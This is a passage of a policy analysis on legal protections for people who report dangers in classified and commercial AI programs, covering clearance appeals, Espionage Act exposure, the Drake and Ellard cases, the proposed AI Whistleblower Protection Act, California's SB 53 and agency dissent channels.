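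An employee who challenges the revocation of her clearance must show that her disclosure was a contributing factor. The agency then has to prove only by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have revoked the clearance anyway. The person deciding, who also works for the agency, must give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. If she wins, the agency must restore her as nearly as practicable to her former position, and it may pay compensatory damages of up to $300,000, which could be less than a senior AI engineer loses in a year.

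The statutory time limits, from the U.S. Code and the panel statute, are long.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Suspension during an investigation, with no right of appeal | 1 year, or longer if the agency head certifies that this is needed to prevent imminent harm |
| Filing an appeal within the agency | 90 days from notice of the decision |
| Fact-finding by an inspector general | 180 days, with extensions |
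| Filing an appeal to the Director of National Intelligence | 60 days; no deadline for the Director's decision |
| External Review Panel, if the ICIG convenes one | 270 days |
| Agency head's answer to the panel | 90 days |

Even if the evaluator filed every appeal on the first day she could and nobody asked for an extension, the suspension, the fact-finding, the panel and the agency's answer could take 905 days, plus the time for any steps without deadlines. By then the model she warned about would have been in service for years and probably replaced.

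Congress asked agencies to let people keep their "government employment status" during an appeal where practicable. For a civil servant, this can mean unclassified work or paid leave. A contractor's employee has no such status to keep, so the one-year suspension hurts her most, because her company may let her go before there is a decision she can appeal.

### When a disclosure becomes a crime

The Espionage Act covers much more than spying. Its main provisions apply to information "relating to the national defense," a phrase courts have read broadly, as long as the government keeps the information closely held. Leaking it is a crime even if the recipient is an American who never publishes it, and so is keeping a document without the right to do so. For spoken information, prosecutors must show that the speaker had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country,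 but they needn't show this for documents. A separate law covers intelligence from intercepted communications, which would include much of what an NSA model processes.

An evaluator who is trying to act responsibly could still break these laws by taking test logs home so that nobody can delete them, describing the model's behavior to a trusted colleague on another project, or showing a draft of her complaint to an uncleared lawyer. A report to an inspector general through a secure channel is lawful because the inspector general is entitled to receive it.

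Courts have consistently held that a good motive is no defense under the Espionage Act. A person who knows that the conduct is unlawful acts "willfully," even while hoping to save lives. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defense magazine in 1984. He argued that Congress had aimed the Act at spies, whereas he had informed the press. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988, holding that the Act made no exception for leaks to the press. Daniel Hale, who had worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that conscience led him to leak documents about drone killings. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

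A judge may consider motive at sentencing. Courts exclude it at trial because the harm from a leak doesn't depend on why someone leaked, and because nearly any defendant could claim a public purpose. To test that claim, a jury would have to decide whether the secret program was justified, and the government might have to reveal more secrets to defend it. These difficulties are real, but excluding motive leaves a jury with no legal way to distinguish a person who exposed a lethal defect from one who leaked to settle a grudge.

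Going to Congress is safer, but it also needs care. In Just Security's *Needed*, a former CIA whistleblower recalls smuggling more than 100 classified documents out of the agency's headquarters for the Senate intelligence committee. He had first demanded a letter from the committee authorizing him to hand them over, and he believes he might otherwise have been prosecuted. Staff today should not copy his method. The committee took no action on his complaint, but its staff told the CIA about his visit.

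### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior official at the NSA in 2001. He objected to Trailblazer, an expensive contractor-built system for analyzing digital communications, and believed the agency had wrongly abandoned ThinThread, a cheaper in-house system with better privacy safeguards. He raised these concerns with his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional investigators. In 2002, three former NSA employees and a former House intelligence committee staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Drake gave information to the investigators without putting his name on the complaint. The investigators' report, finished in December 2004, supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, but it was classified.

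Drake then contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, who published articles about waste at the agency. He has always said that he gave her only unclassified information. Meanwhile, the FBI was looking for the source of a different story, the *New York Times* report on warrantless wiretapping. Agents searched the homes of the four complainants in July 2007 and Drake's that November. He left the NSA the following year.

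In April 2010, a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five were for keeping national defense information, and the rest were for obstruction and false statements. None charged him with giving secrets to the reporter. His lawyers said that some of the documents concerned his cooperation with the Pentagon's inspector general. J. William Leonard, who had overseen the government's classification system under President George W. Bush, said that one of them should never have been classified.

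Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped all ten counts against Drake rather than reveal information about NSA technology in court. He pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer and received a year's probation and community service. The judge called it "unconscionable" that Drake had waited more than two years between the search and the indictment. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

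Drake's case is an imperfect test of the official channels because his dealings with the reporter gave the FBI a legitimate reason to investigate him. The four complainants are a better test. Prosecutors never charged any of them, but agents searched their homes. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had exposed Drake to criminal investigators and improperly destroyed records that could have helped his defense. In 2016, the Office of Special Counsel found a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, which was enough to ask for an investigation but did not establish that the allegations were true.

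PPD-19 did not exist when this happened. It might have given Drake a claim over his job and clearance, but it gives no immunity from prosecution. The evaluator should therefore leave her evidence on the classified system, write down the file names and dates there, and ask the inspector general to preserve the records. She should not keep a private copy, even of the complaint.

### George Ellard

In February 2014, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, told an audience at Georgetown University that Edward Snowden could have brought his concerns to him. In December 2016, POGO reported that an External Review Panel had found that Ellard retaliated against an NSA whistleblower.

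The panel of inspectors general from the Justice Department, the Treasury and the CIA reached its finding that May after about eight months. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, responded by proposing to dismiss Ellard. POGO called the case the first real test of the new procedure.

Up to that point, PPD-19 had worked better than its critics expected. Three officials from outside the agency ruled against a member of their own profession, and the agency head accepted their finding though he could have rejected it. But Ellard appealed to the Defense Secretary's office, which had the final say and, according to later accounts, cleared him. The panel's report and the grounds for the appeal decision remain unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether the panel nearly ended an innocent man's career or the department wrongly overrode the most independent review available to intelligence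 staff.

An intelligence employee normally takes a reprisal claim to her agency's inspector general, but in this case the inspector general was the accused. A program's written procedure should therefore name a second office to handle claims against the office that normally receives them.

### How often claims succeed

The ICIG's office began an evaluation of reprisal cases at six intelligence agencies but never published it. The *Daily Beast* reported in 2018 that the evaluators examined 190 cases and found that the agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in one, which took 742 days. Some of the 190 cases were still open, including one from 2010, so the success rate among completed cases was somewhat higher than one in 190.

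Figures from the Pentagon's inspector general look different because they count retaliating officials and their targets. A briefing that *Roll Call* described in 2018 listed 350 officials who had retaliated against or tried to intimidate 195 people since fiscal 2013. Investigators do sometimes find reprisal, then, but without the number of complaints we can't tell how often. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that military reprisal investigations closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014 had taken an average of 526 days, against a requirement of 180.

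Substantiation rates are easy to misread. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints, rejects 80 after a first look, investigates the other 20 and upholds 2. It can truthfully report a rate of 2 percent of complaints received or 10 percent of complaints investigated. Cases that settle early may not appear as successes, even when the employee got what she wanted.

A low success rate doesn't prove that investigators are biased, because some complainants mistake an ordinary bad evaluation for revenge and others suffered real reprisals but can't prove them. It also doesn't show that agencies rarely retaliate, because people who expect to lose don't file. But one success in 190 is so low that weak complaints probably don't explain all of it, especially since the agencies were judging themselves. An independent body would have to review a sample of the rejected cases to find out whether bias played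 a part.

A classified AI program will be too small for percentages to mean much. Its overseers would learn more by asking whether each person who filed a report still has her job and clearance a year later and, if not, who made the decision.

### Who should decide

The argument for leaving clearance decisions to the executive branch is that the risks are unequal. If an agency wrongly removes someone's access, it harms one person and can compensate her, but if it wrongly leaves access in place, it may lose a source or model weights that an adversary can then copy forever. Officials sometimes have to act within hours on evidence too weak for court. If every suspension could lead to a lawsuit, they might hesitate, and an employee under suspicion could file a complaint to protect herself.

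In *Egan*, the Supreme Court said that judges should hold back unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise." Some officials stretch this into a claim that the president may revoke a clearance for any reason. The Federation of American Scientists notes that people often read *Egan* this way, but that Louis Fisher disputed the reading in a 2009 paper for the Law Library of Congress. Under the Court's wording, Congress could provide for some outside review, although the executive branch would probably challenge the law. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* urges Congress to act and notes that a bipartisan commission on secrecy, created in 1994, made a new statute its first recommendation.

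Advocates want independent enforcement. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* argues that the present system leaves enforcement to the people who allowed the retaliation. It calls for independent adjudicators with power to grant relief, and for a right to sue anyone who deliberately exposes a whistleblower's identity. The Just Security article proposes letting intelligence staff take complaints to the Office of Special Counsel and providing them with private lawyers, whom the government would have to clear within 30 days. The lawyers would help the evaluator more than their modest cost suggests, because a cleared lawyer would stop most of the mistakes that could send her to prison.

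The same article proposes a limited right to go public. An employee who had first reported to an inspector general or to Congress could lawfully release the records if the recipient published no findings within 180 days. The right would cover only improperly classified records, such as those classified to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. The evaluator's logs could reveal how to make a military model misbehave, which is a proper reason to keep them secret, so the proposal would not help her. If she misjudged the classification, she could go to prison.

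A better approach would separate two questions that current law combines. Whether a person can be trusted with secrets is a prediction, and the agency should keep making it. Whether an official started a security investigation because of her report is a question about the past, which an outside judge can answer from emails, dates and testimony. A drafter could propose the following rule:

> An independent adjudicator with the necessary clearances must decide whether a protected disclosure contributed to the suspension or revocation of a person's clearance. If it did, the agency must pay the person's lost earnings in full, and officials who had no part in the first decision must make a new decision about the person's access. The agency must pay the person's salary during any suspension that lasts more than 60 days. Contractors' employees have the same rights.

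The agency could still keep out an employee it distrusted, but it would have to compensate her if it had acted in retaliation. Someone who really was a security risk might occasionally collect money. That is tolerable because she would first have to prove that her report contributed to the agency's decision, and she would still be kept out.

There is less reason to defer to agencies on job reprisals, which don't involve a prediction about secrets. Congress could make the External Review Panel's decisions binding, require the ICIG to convene a panel whenever an agency head rejects an inspector general's finding, and explicitly adopt the civil service burden of proof. It should also repeal the exception for national security terminations or let the panel review those terminations. Agencies would object to outsiders choosing their staff, but the panel consists of inspectors general who already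 handle the government's secrets, and it could order payment in the rare case where reinstating the employee would be unsafe.

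## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give people who work on AI for private companies a federal right to sue over reprisal, even if the danger they reported didn't involve breaking the law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025. They wrote it with commercial laboratories in mind, but it would also help contractors' employees on classified programs, especially those who work for intelligence agencies. It probably wouldn't cover government employees, and it couldn't restore anyone's security clearance.

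### The reports it would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." The first is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. A worker who reports badly guarded model weights would not have to explain who might steal them or whom the theft would hurt, though she may have to under current law.

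The technology counts as "emerging" only if it matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art at the time. A small model trained for one intelligence task might not qualify, even if stealing it would reveal what the agency is watching. The definition is also limited to weaknesses that could let someone acquire the technology, so it would not cover one that let an adversary secretly alter a model without copying it.

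An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The contractor statutes don't mention national security, so adding it would help someone who reports that a model gives analysts false warnings but who can't identify a likely victim. The courts' strict reading of "substantial and specific" would probably still apply.

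Under this wording, the violation is the failure to respond to a danger. When the evaluator submits her first test report, nobody has had a chance to respond, so her company could argue that she has not reported a violation. Her position is stronger once the program manager has read the report and ordered the model into service anyway. The text is narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects employees who disclose a danger, though the sponsors probably intended that broader protection. If the bill passed unchanged, an employee should state what response the danger requires and by when, and report again if the date passes without that response.

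### Workers, employers and recipients

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but not job applicants. Employers could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or blacklist covered workers for making a protected report. Because former staff are covered, a company could not lawfully retaliate for a protected report by warning other laboratories against hiring someone who had resigned.

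The bill would protect workers who report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect workers who report internally to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, and people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

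The list doesn't include inspectors general. A court might count the Pentagon inspector general's office as a law enforcement agency because it has criminal investigators, but 10 U.S.C. 4701 names inspectors general explicitly. The program manager is even less likely to qualify, because he is a customer of the evaluator's company, not its employee or regulator. So the bill might not protect the report she has already made to him, although 10 U.S.C. 4701 may.

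### From the Labor Department to a jury

A worker would start by filing a complaint with the Labor Department under a procedure that Congress created for airline employees in 2000 (49 U.S.C. 42121(b)). The department would investigate and could order the company to reinstate the worker while the case continued. If either side objected to the findings, an administrative law judge would hold a hearing.

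Suppose the bill were law and the company fired the evaluator on March 1, 2027. The airline procedure allows 90 days to complain, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline for this step, so she would probably have until May 30. If she filed on April 1 and the department had not issued a final decision by September 28, 180 days later, she could take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury, unless she had delayed the case in bad faith. If the department did issue a final decision within the 180 days, she could only appeal it to a federal appeals court, but contested cases rarely finish that fast.

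A whistleblower would probably have only 90 days to file the complaint that must come before a lawsuit, a limit Legal 500 overlooks when it describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file. The six-year limit applies to the lawsuit, and the bill also sets a limit of three years from when the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. It doesn't state whether the earlier or the later date controls. A worker usually knows at once that she has been fired, so the earlier date would give her three years. However, the absolute limit of ten years makes sense only if the later date controls. Relying on the longer periods is risky until Congress clarifies them.

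The burden of proof has a similar gap. The airline procedure uses the same burdens of proof as an ordinary civil service case, and the employer's is heavier than the worker's. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a worker under these rules doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

Sayidali and colleagues recount a dispute at OpenAI that shows why it matters what a whistleblower has to prove. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court would have the same difficulty if she had to prove what her managers were thinking.

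S. 1792 applies the airline rules to complaints at the Labor Department but doesn't expressly apply them to cases in district court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, expressly applies them to both. A company could therefore argue that a worker who goes to court must meet a harder test by proving that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report.

### What the evaluator could win

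Suppose the company pays the evaluator $20,000 a month and fires her for a protected report, and she is out of work for nine months before she wins her job back. Her back pay is $180,000. The bill would double this to $360,000 and add interest, legal costs and compensation for other losses. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, she would receive $180,000, plus costs and other damages.

If she had earned $50,000 from consulting in those nine months, a court would normally subtract that sum. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed," which suggests that the court would subtract the earnings before doubling. She would then receive $260,000, instead of the $310,000 she would receive if the court subtracted them afterward.

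If the company moved the evaluator from model testing to user manuals at the same pay, she would have no lost wages to double, but she could still get her old duties back and compensation for the harm to her career. The bill also doesn't specify whether "back pay" includes shares that would have vested after a dismissal. This matters because many AI companies pay senior staff largely in shares, as Daniel Kokotajlo's case at OpenAI showed.

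Losing a clearance could reduce the award for someone in classified work. If the government suspended the evaluator's clearance two months after her company fired her, the company would argue that she could not have done the job after that. Her back pay might then stop at $40,000, or $80,000 when doubled.

Under the bill, no contract, including a severance agreement, could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before she files a claim. But the bill sets no penalty for asking staff to sign such a contract, and a worker who doesn't know the law may obey the contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a stronger rule, which forbids companies to impede people from contacting it about violations. In 2015, it fined the defense contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee the statement had silenced.

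The waiver ban would protect a worker's rights under the bill. Those rights cover only lawful disclosures, so the ban would not cancel the secrecy agreement that comes with a clearance.

### Would it bind the government?

The bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays someone for work. Courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that federal agencies such as the Postal Service could not ask the patent office to review a patent under a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner, because nothing in the statute overcame the presumption.

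Someone suing an agency would also have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government for money unless Congress has clearly allowed it. In 2024, the Supreme Court allowed a borrower to sue the Agriculture Department under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because that law defines "person" to include a government agency. S. 1792 lists officers, employees, contractors, companies and any "other individual or entity." An employee could argue that an agency is an "entity," but that is a weak basis for finding that Congress clearly allowed the suit.

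Even naming an agency in a whistleblower statute may not be enough to let its employees bring claims against it. Congress added the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the list of employers in the nuclear whistleblower statute in 2005, but a federal appeals court held in 2021 that the commission was still immune from a claim by Michael Peck, an engineer there. The part of the statute that authorized remedies referred to a "person," and the court refused to assume that this meant an agency.

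S. 1792 would therefore probably not protect a civil servant in the Super Intelligence Office, an NSA analyst or a soldier. The evaluator also could not use it against the program manager personally, because he doesn't pay her.

### What it would do for a contractor's evaluator

The evaluator's company is a "person" and pays her, so she could bring a claim. If her contract is with an ordinary Pentagon office, she already has most of what the bill offers. She would gain the doubled back pay, the reference to national security and the clause on stolen technology. But 10 U.S.C. 4701 gives her three years to complain and a clearer list of recipients. The bill does not replace that statute, so she should consider claims under both.

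If the NSA signed the contract, the bill would change much more. The general contractor statutes exclude intelligence work, and 50 U.S.C. 3234 doesn't let her sue. S. 1792 has no intelligence exclusion, so as written it would let her sue her company. The sponsors may not have intended this. The company would argue that Congress had already created a separate system for intelligence contractors and would not have replaced it without saying so. She would answer that the bill covers any employer in commerce and that a court should not add an exception Congress left out.

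She would still have to show that her report was a "lawful act." The bill lets her report to any member of Congress, but it doesn't change the rules on who may hear classified information. Her company's general counsel, for instance, may not have the necessary clearance. She could also lose her claim by putting one classified sentence in an unclassified email, because the company could argue that the whole report was unlawful, even if the warning was correct and reached the right person.

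The Labor Department would be an awkward place to bring the case. Its judges can seal or exclude classified evidence, but the bill doesn't require the department to have investigators with the right clearances. The evaluator should write an unclassified complaint that gives the date of her report, its recipient, the date of the reprisal and the name of a cleared official who can confirm the rest. She should not describe the model's behavior or mission.

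In court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. If the company could not defend itself without that evidence, the judge might dismiss the case. In 2005, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a CIA officer's race discrimination suit because the case would have required secret details about the agency's staff and operations. The evaluator would have a better chance if her dispute depended on ordinary facts, such as an email in which a supervisor complained about her report to Congress.

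The bill could not restore her clearance, because the agency that controls it isn't an employer under the bill and *Egan* would still apply. A judge could order the company to reinstate her, but she could not do the job unless she won a separate claim under 50 U.S.C. 3341(j).

### The bill in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which handles employment law. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor of S. 1792, said that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill.

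A year later, the committee had not acted. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried another route by submitting amendment SA 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill, S. 4784. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, as it did with hundreds of others. An amendment ordered to lie on the table can be considered later but has not been adopted.

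In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 reports the attempt but doesn't name an objector, and it describes the bill as still pending on November 5. Like the contractor bills, S. 1792 will lapse on January 3, 2027, if it is not law by then.

The protections could become law through the final defense act even if S. 1792 never leaves committee, so anyone checking their status can search that act for the phrase "AI security vulnerability." A tracker that follows only the bill may not show the change. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no activity on the bill, although its sponsors had submitted the defense act amendment the month before.

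### California's law and the rival federal draft

California already has a whistleblower law for AI staff. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models and protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The table compares it with S. 1792 and the statute that covers the evaluator now.

| | S. 1792 (bill) | SB 53 (in force) | 10 U.S.C. 4701 (in force) |
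|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Safety staff of frontier developers | Employees of defense and NASA contractors |
| Danger | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to safety, health or national security | Specific and substantial danger to health or safety from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger to health or safety |
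| Inspectors general | Not named | Probably covered as a "federal authority" | Named |
| Intelligence contracts | No exclusion | No exclusion, but "catastrophic risk" leaves out lawful federal activity | Excluded |
| Lost wages | Double back pay | No set multiple | Single back pay |

SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the law's safety rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework, even if the reports don't involve a catastrophe. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. S. 1792 doesn't require companies to set up a reporting process.

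The most important part of SB 53 for classified work is probably its exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the evaluator warned that a military model could cause many deaths on an authorized mission, her company could argue that the mission was lawful federal activity. She could reply that nobody had authorized the model to exceed its instructions. No court has settled which argument is right, so she should not rely on SB 53 alone.

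In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law that would regulate AI developers. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as rules on transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 stronger and say the draft shares its main strengths only "to an extent."

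The draft could still make S. 1792 more useful. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Breaking one of these rules would violate federal law related to AI, so under S. 1792 an employee could report it without proving a danger. But for three years the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The final wording would determine whether this displaces SB 53's protections for employees or only its rules for models.

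### The case for and against

The 22 groups that wrote to Cassidy argued that insiders have consistently been among the first to warn of technological risks, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal." Obernolte argues on national security grounds that people who identify threats in increasingly powerful AI must be able to speak up without fear of retaliation. His argument applies strongly to classified programs, where a foreign government would gain most from stealing model weights and few outsiders could notice poor security.

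Congress protected corporate whistleblowers after Enron collapsed and strengthened the rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues want it to act on AI before a comparable disaster. But they think the current proposals don't deal with all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet, and that tools in other federal whistleblower laws would help. One such tool is the commission's rule against restrictive agreements, which would let a regulator act against a company before anyone lost their job.

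Employers have reasonable grounds to object. The bill applies to companies of any size, and an employee needs only a reasonable belief to be protected, so a small company could face an expensive case over a warning that turned out to be wrong. The phrase "appropriately respond" is vague, and two engineers may disagree about whether more tests were enough or the company should have withdrawn the model. The employee could also take trade secrets to any of 535 members of Congress, many of whose offices have no experience handling them.

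The reasonable-belief rule is justified despite its drawbacks, because an employee who had to be certain would often wait until the harm had happened. The vagueness of "appropriately respond" is a better objection. Congress could reduce it by protecting any report of a substantial and specific danger, however the company responded. A court would then judge the employee's warning without having to decide whether the company's safety decision was correct. Trade secrets are a smaller problem in classified work, where the employee already has to choose a recipient who can protect the information.

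A more basic objection is that the bill duplicates existing law. This is partly true for the Pentagon contractor's evaluator, who can already sue, but not for intelligence contractors' employees. It is also not true for staff of purely commercial laboratories, who have no general federal protection for warning about dangers that break no law.

### Amendments for classified programs

The easiest changes would help contractors' employees. A drafter could propose the following text:

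Under the Act, whistleblowers may report to inspectors general and to officials who oversee a government contract. A report of a substantial and specific danger is protected even if no one has had a chance to respond to it. A government official's request does not excuse a reprisal. The same burdens of proof apply at the Labor Department and in district court.

This would protect the evaluator's original report to the program manager and prevent her company from defending her dismissal by saying the manager had requested it. Congress should also give her at least a year to file with the Labor Department, since someone who has just lost her job and can't describe her work to an ordinary lawyer may need more than 90 days to find help.

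Classified evidence needs its own rule:

If a complaint involves classified information, the Secretary of Labor must assign investigators with the necessary clearances within 30 days. The contracting agency's inspector general must preserve the relevant records. A worker who tried in good faith to follow the rules for classified information keeps her protection from her employer despite a minor error.

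The last sentence would apply only to the worker's claim against the company. The government could still discipline her for the error or, in a serious case, prosecute her. Without that limit, agencies would have good reason to oppose the amendment. Congress could also let a cleared adjudicator hear the claim if the state secrets privilege would otherwise end it, so that the worker would still get a decision while the evidence stayed out of open court.

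To cover government employees, Congress could add federal agencies to the definition of "employer" and waive their immunity in the remedies section. But that would send civil servants to the Labor Department while the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board handled their other reprisal claims. A simpler option would be to add the new AI categories to the statutes that already cover these people: 5 U.S.C. 2302 for civil servants, 10 U.S.C. 1034 for service members, and 50 U.S.C. 3234 for intelligence staff. The new categories would be of limited use to intelligence staff unless Congress also made the External Review Panel's decisions binding.

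Congress should amend the clearance provision, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), to protect reports of an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation and to add members of Congress to the main list of recipients. A worker could then use the same report to challenge both her dismissal and the loss of her clearance.

These changes would bring in the armed services and intelligence committees, and the bill could stall in any of them. The annual defense bill is the most practical way to pass the changes, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and both sets of committees already negotiate over it. If the bill's managers would accept only one line, it should add inspectors general to the list of recipients. That would cost the government almost nothing, and most people in a classified program can report more safely to an inspector general than to anyone else.

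## Dissent channels already used inside government

Some federal agencies give staff a formal way to contest a decision without alleging a violation or proving a danger. The State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Energy Department and NASA have the best-known procedures. All four agencies handle secret or sensitive work, and none lets a dissenter veto a decision. The procedures differ most in whether the agency delays the decision until it has answered the dissent.

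| Channel | Who may file | Who answers | How fast | Protection | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State: Dissent Channel | US citizen employees, not contractors | Policy Planning Staff | Normally 30–60 working days | Ban on reprisal and on revealing the author | No |
| NRC: non-concurrence | Employees who help write or review a document | Managers responsible for the document | Before they issue it | Ban on reprisal | Usually |
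| NRC: differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, after a panel's review | Goal of 135 business days | Ban on reprisal; someone else may file for the author | No, unless managers see an immediate danger |
| Energy: differing professional opinion | Federal and contractors' employees | A senior manager, after a panel's review | Target dates for each step | Ban on reprisal | No, but a separate rule lets workers stop imminently dangerous work |
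| NASA: formal dissent | Members of a program or project team | Successive levels of management, up to the Administrator | No fixed number of days | General policy of open discussion | Normally, but a manager may proceed at risk |

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel grew out of dissent over the Vietnam War. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that more than 50 diplomats signed a letter in 1970 opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Someone leaked it, and President Nixon phoned a senior official to demand that he fire the signers. The department did not fire them. In February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, and in 1972 it made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house think tank, responsible for answering these statements.

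The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the procedure, and later accounts describe the same basic arrangement. An employee writes a telegram or memorandum, which may be classified, about a substantive question of foreign policy. She needs nobody's approval to send it, and an ambassador who disagrees must still transmit it promptly. Policy Planning acknowledges it within two working days and immediately gives copies to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials. Complaints about lawbreaking or waste go to the inspector general instead.

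Managers may not mention a dissent message negatively in a performance evaluation. The inspector general investigates reprisals and leaks of the author's name, and anyone responsible can face discipline. But the author cannot appeal the answer, and the rules don't require anyone to delay the disputed policy.

Staff rarely use the channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year. The most in one year was 33, in 1977. They say that dissents have changed policies and their timing, and that some recent dissents led to new policies. Outsiders can't check much of this because the recent messages are still classified, and Holzer may not be a neutral source, having once overseen the channel.

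Messages signed by many people tend to leak. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message calling for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the text soon reached the *New York Times*. A 2017 message against President Trump's travel ban, signed by about 1,000 people, also leaked. His press secretary said that the signers should "get with the program" or go. Neither message reversed the policy it opposed.

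A message from the US embassy in Kabul shows how difficult it is to measure the influence of dissent. On July 13, 2021, 23 employees warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read and answered the message promptly. Evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States began that month, but the department said it had already been planning them. Kabul fell on August 15. If Policy Planning had taken the 30 working days that the rules treat as normal, its answer would have arrived nine days after the city fell.

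In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the Kabul dissent message. Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent, but eventually let members read a version without the signers' names. Designers of an AI dissent channel should expect the same conflict over any important dissent and decide in advance which committees may read it.

The channel still formally exists. An August 2026 copy of the State Department's manual says staff at overseas posts may use it "without fear of pressure or penalty." Under the 1998 rules, the chair of the Open Forum monitored the channel and cleared replies. But in the State Department's description of its offices, the Open Forum's entry has been marked as under review since April 2025. New employees no longer learn about the channel in orientation, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Raw Story's *US diplomacy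 faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*.

The policy planning office, which answers dissents, also lost its chief, Jeremy Lewin, in late October 2026. Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures before Democrats take control* reports that the department removed him after internal criticism that he had overstepped his role. Lewin denied being fired in a statement to Reuters, saying he had long planned to leave for a private-sector job (*Rubio warns top staff against conflicts of interest*, 2026).

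Staff have reason to be cautious. The State Department now rates diplomats on their "fidelity" to the administration, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025), and 77 percent of the diplomats who answered the union's survey called this a major or moderate concern. Managers aren't allowed to mention a dissent in an evaluation, but they could still give the dissenter a low fidelity score. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) describes a second survey, in which diplomats reported pressure to align their reporting with the administration's views. Only about one in six of the members the union contacted replied, and a State Department adviser dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees." Neither survey measures fear of using the Dissent Channel.

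In 2025, employees of the US Agency for International Development won an award from the diplomats' union for a Dissent Channel message. One recipient told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the secretary of state had publicly denied the message existed.

### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate processes for disagreements over a draft and disagreements over a finished decision. An employee who helps write or review a document can file a non-concurrence, which the NRC describes as a way to make sure managers hear, understand and consider her view. Managers normally respond before they issue the document. Once the agency has adopted a position, she can file a differing professional opinion against it, even if managers already rejected her objection to the draft.

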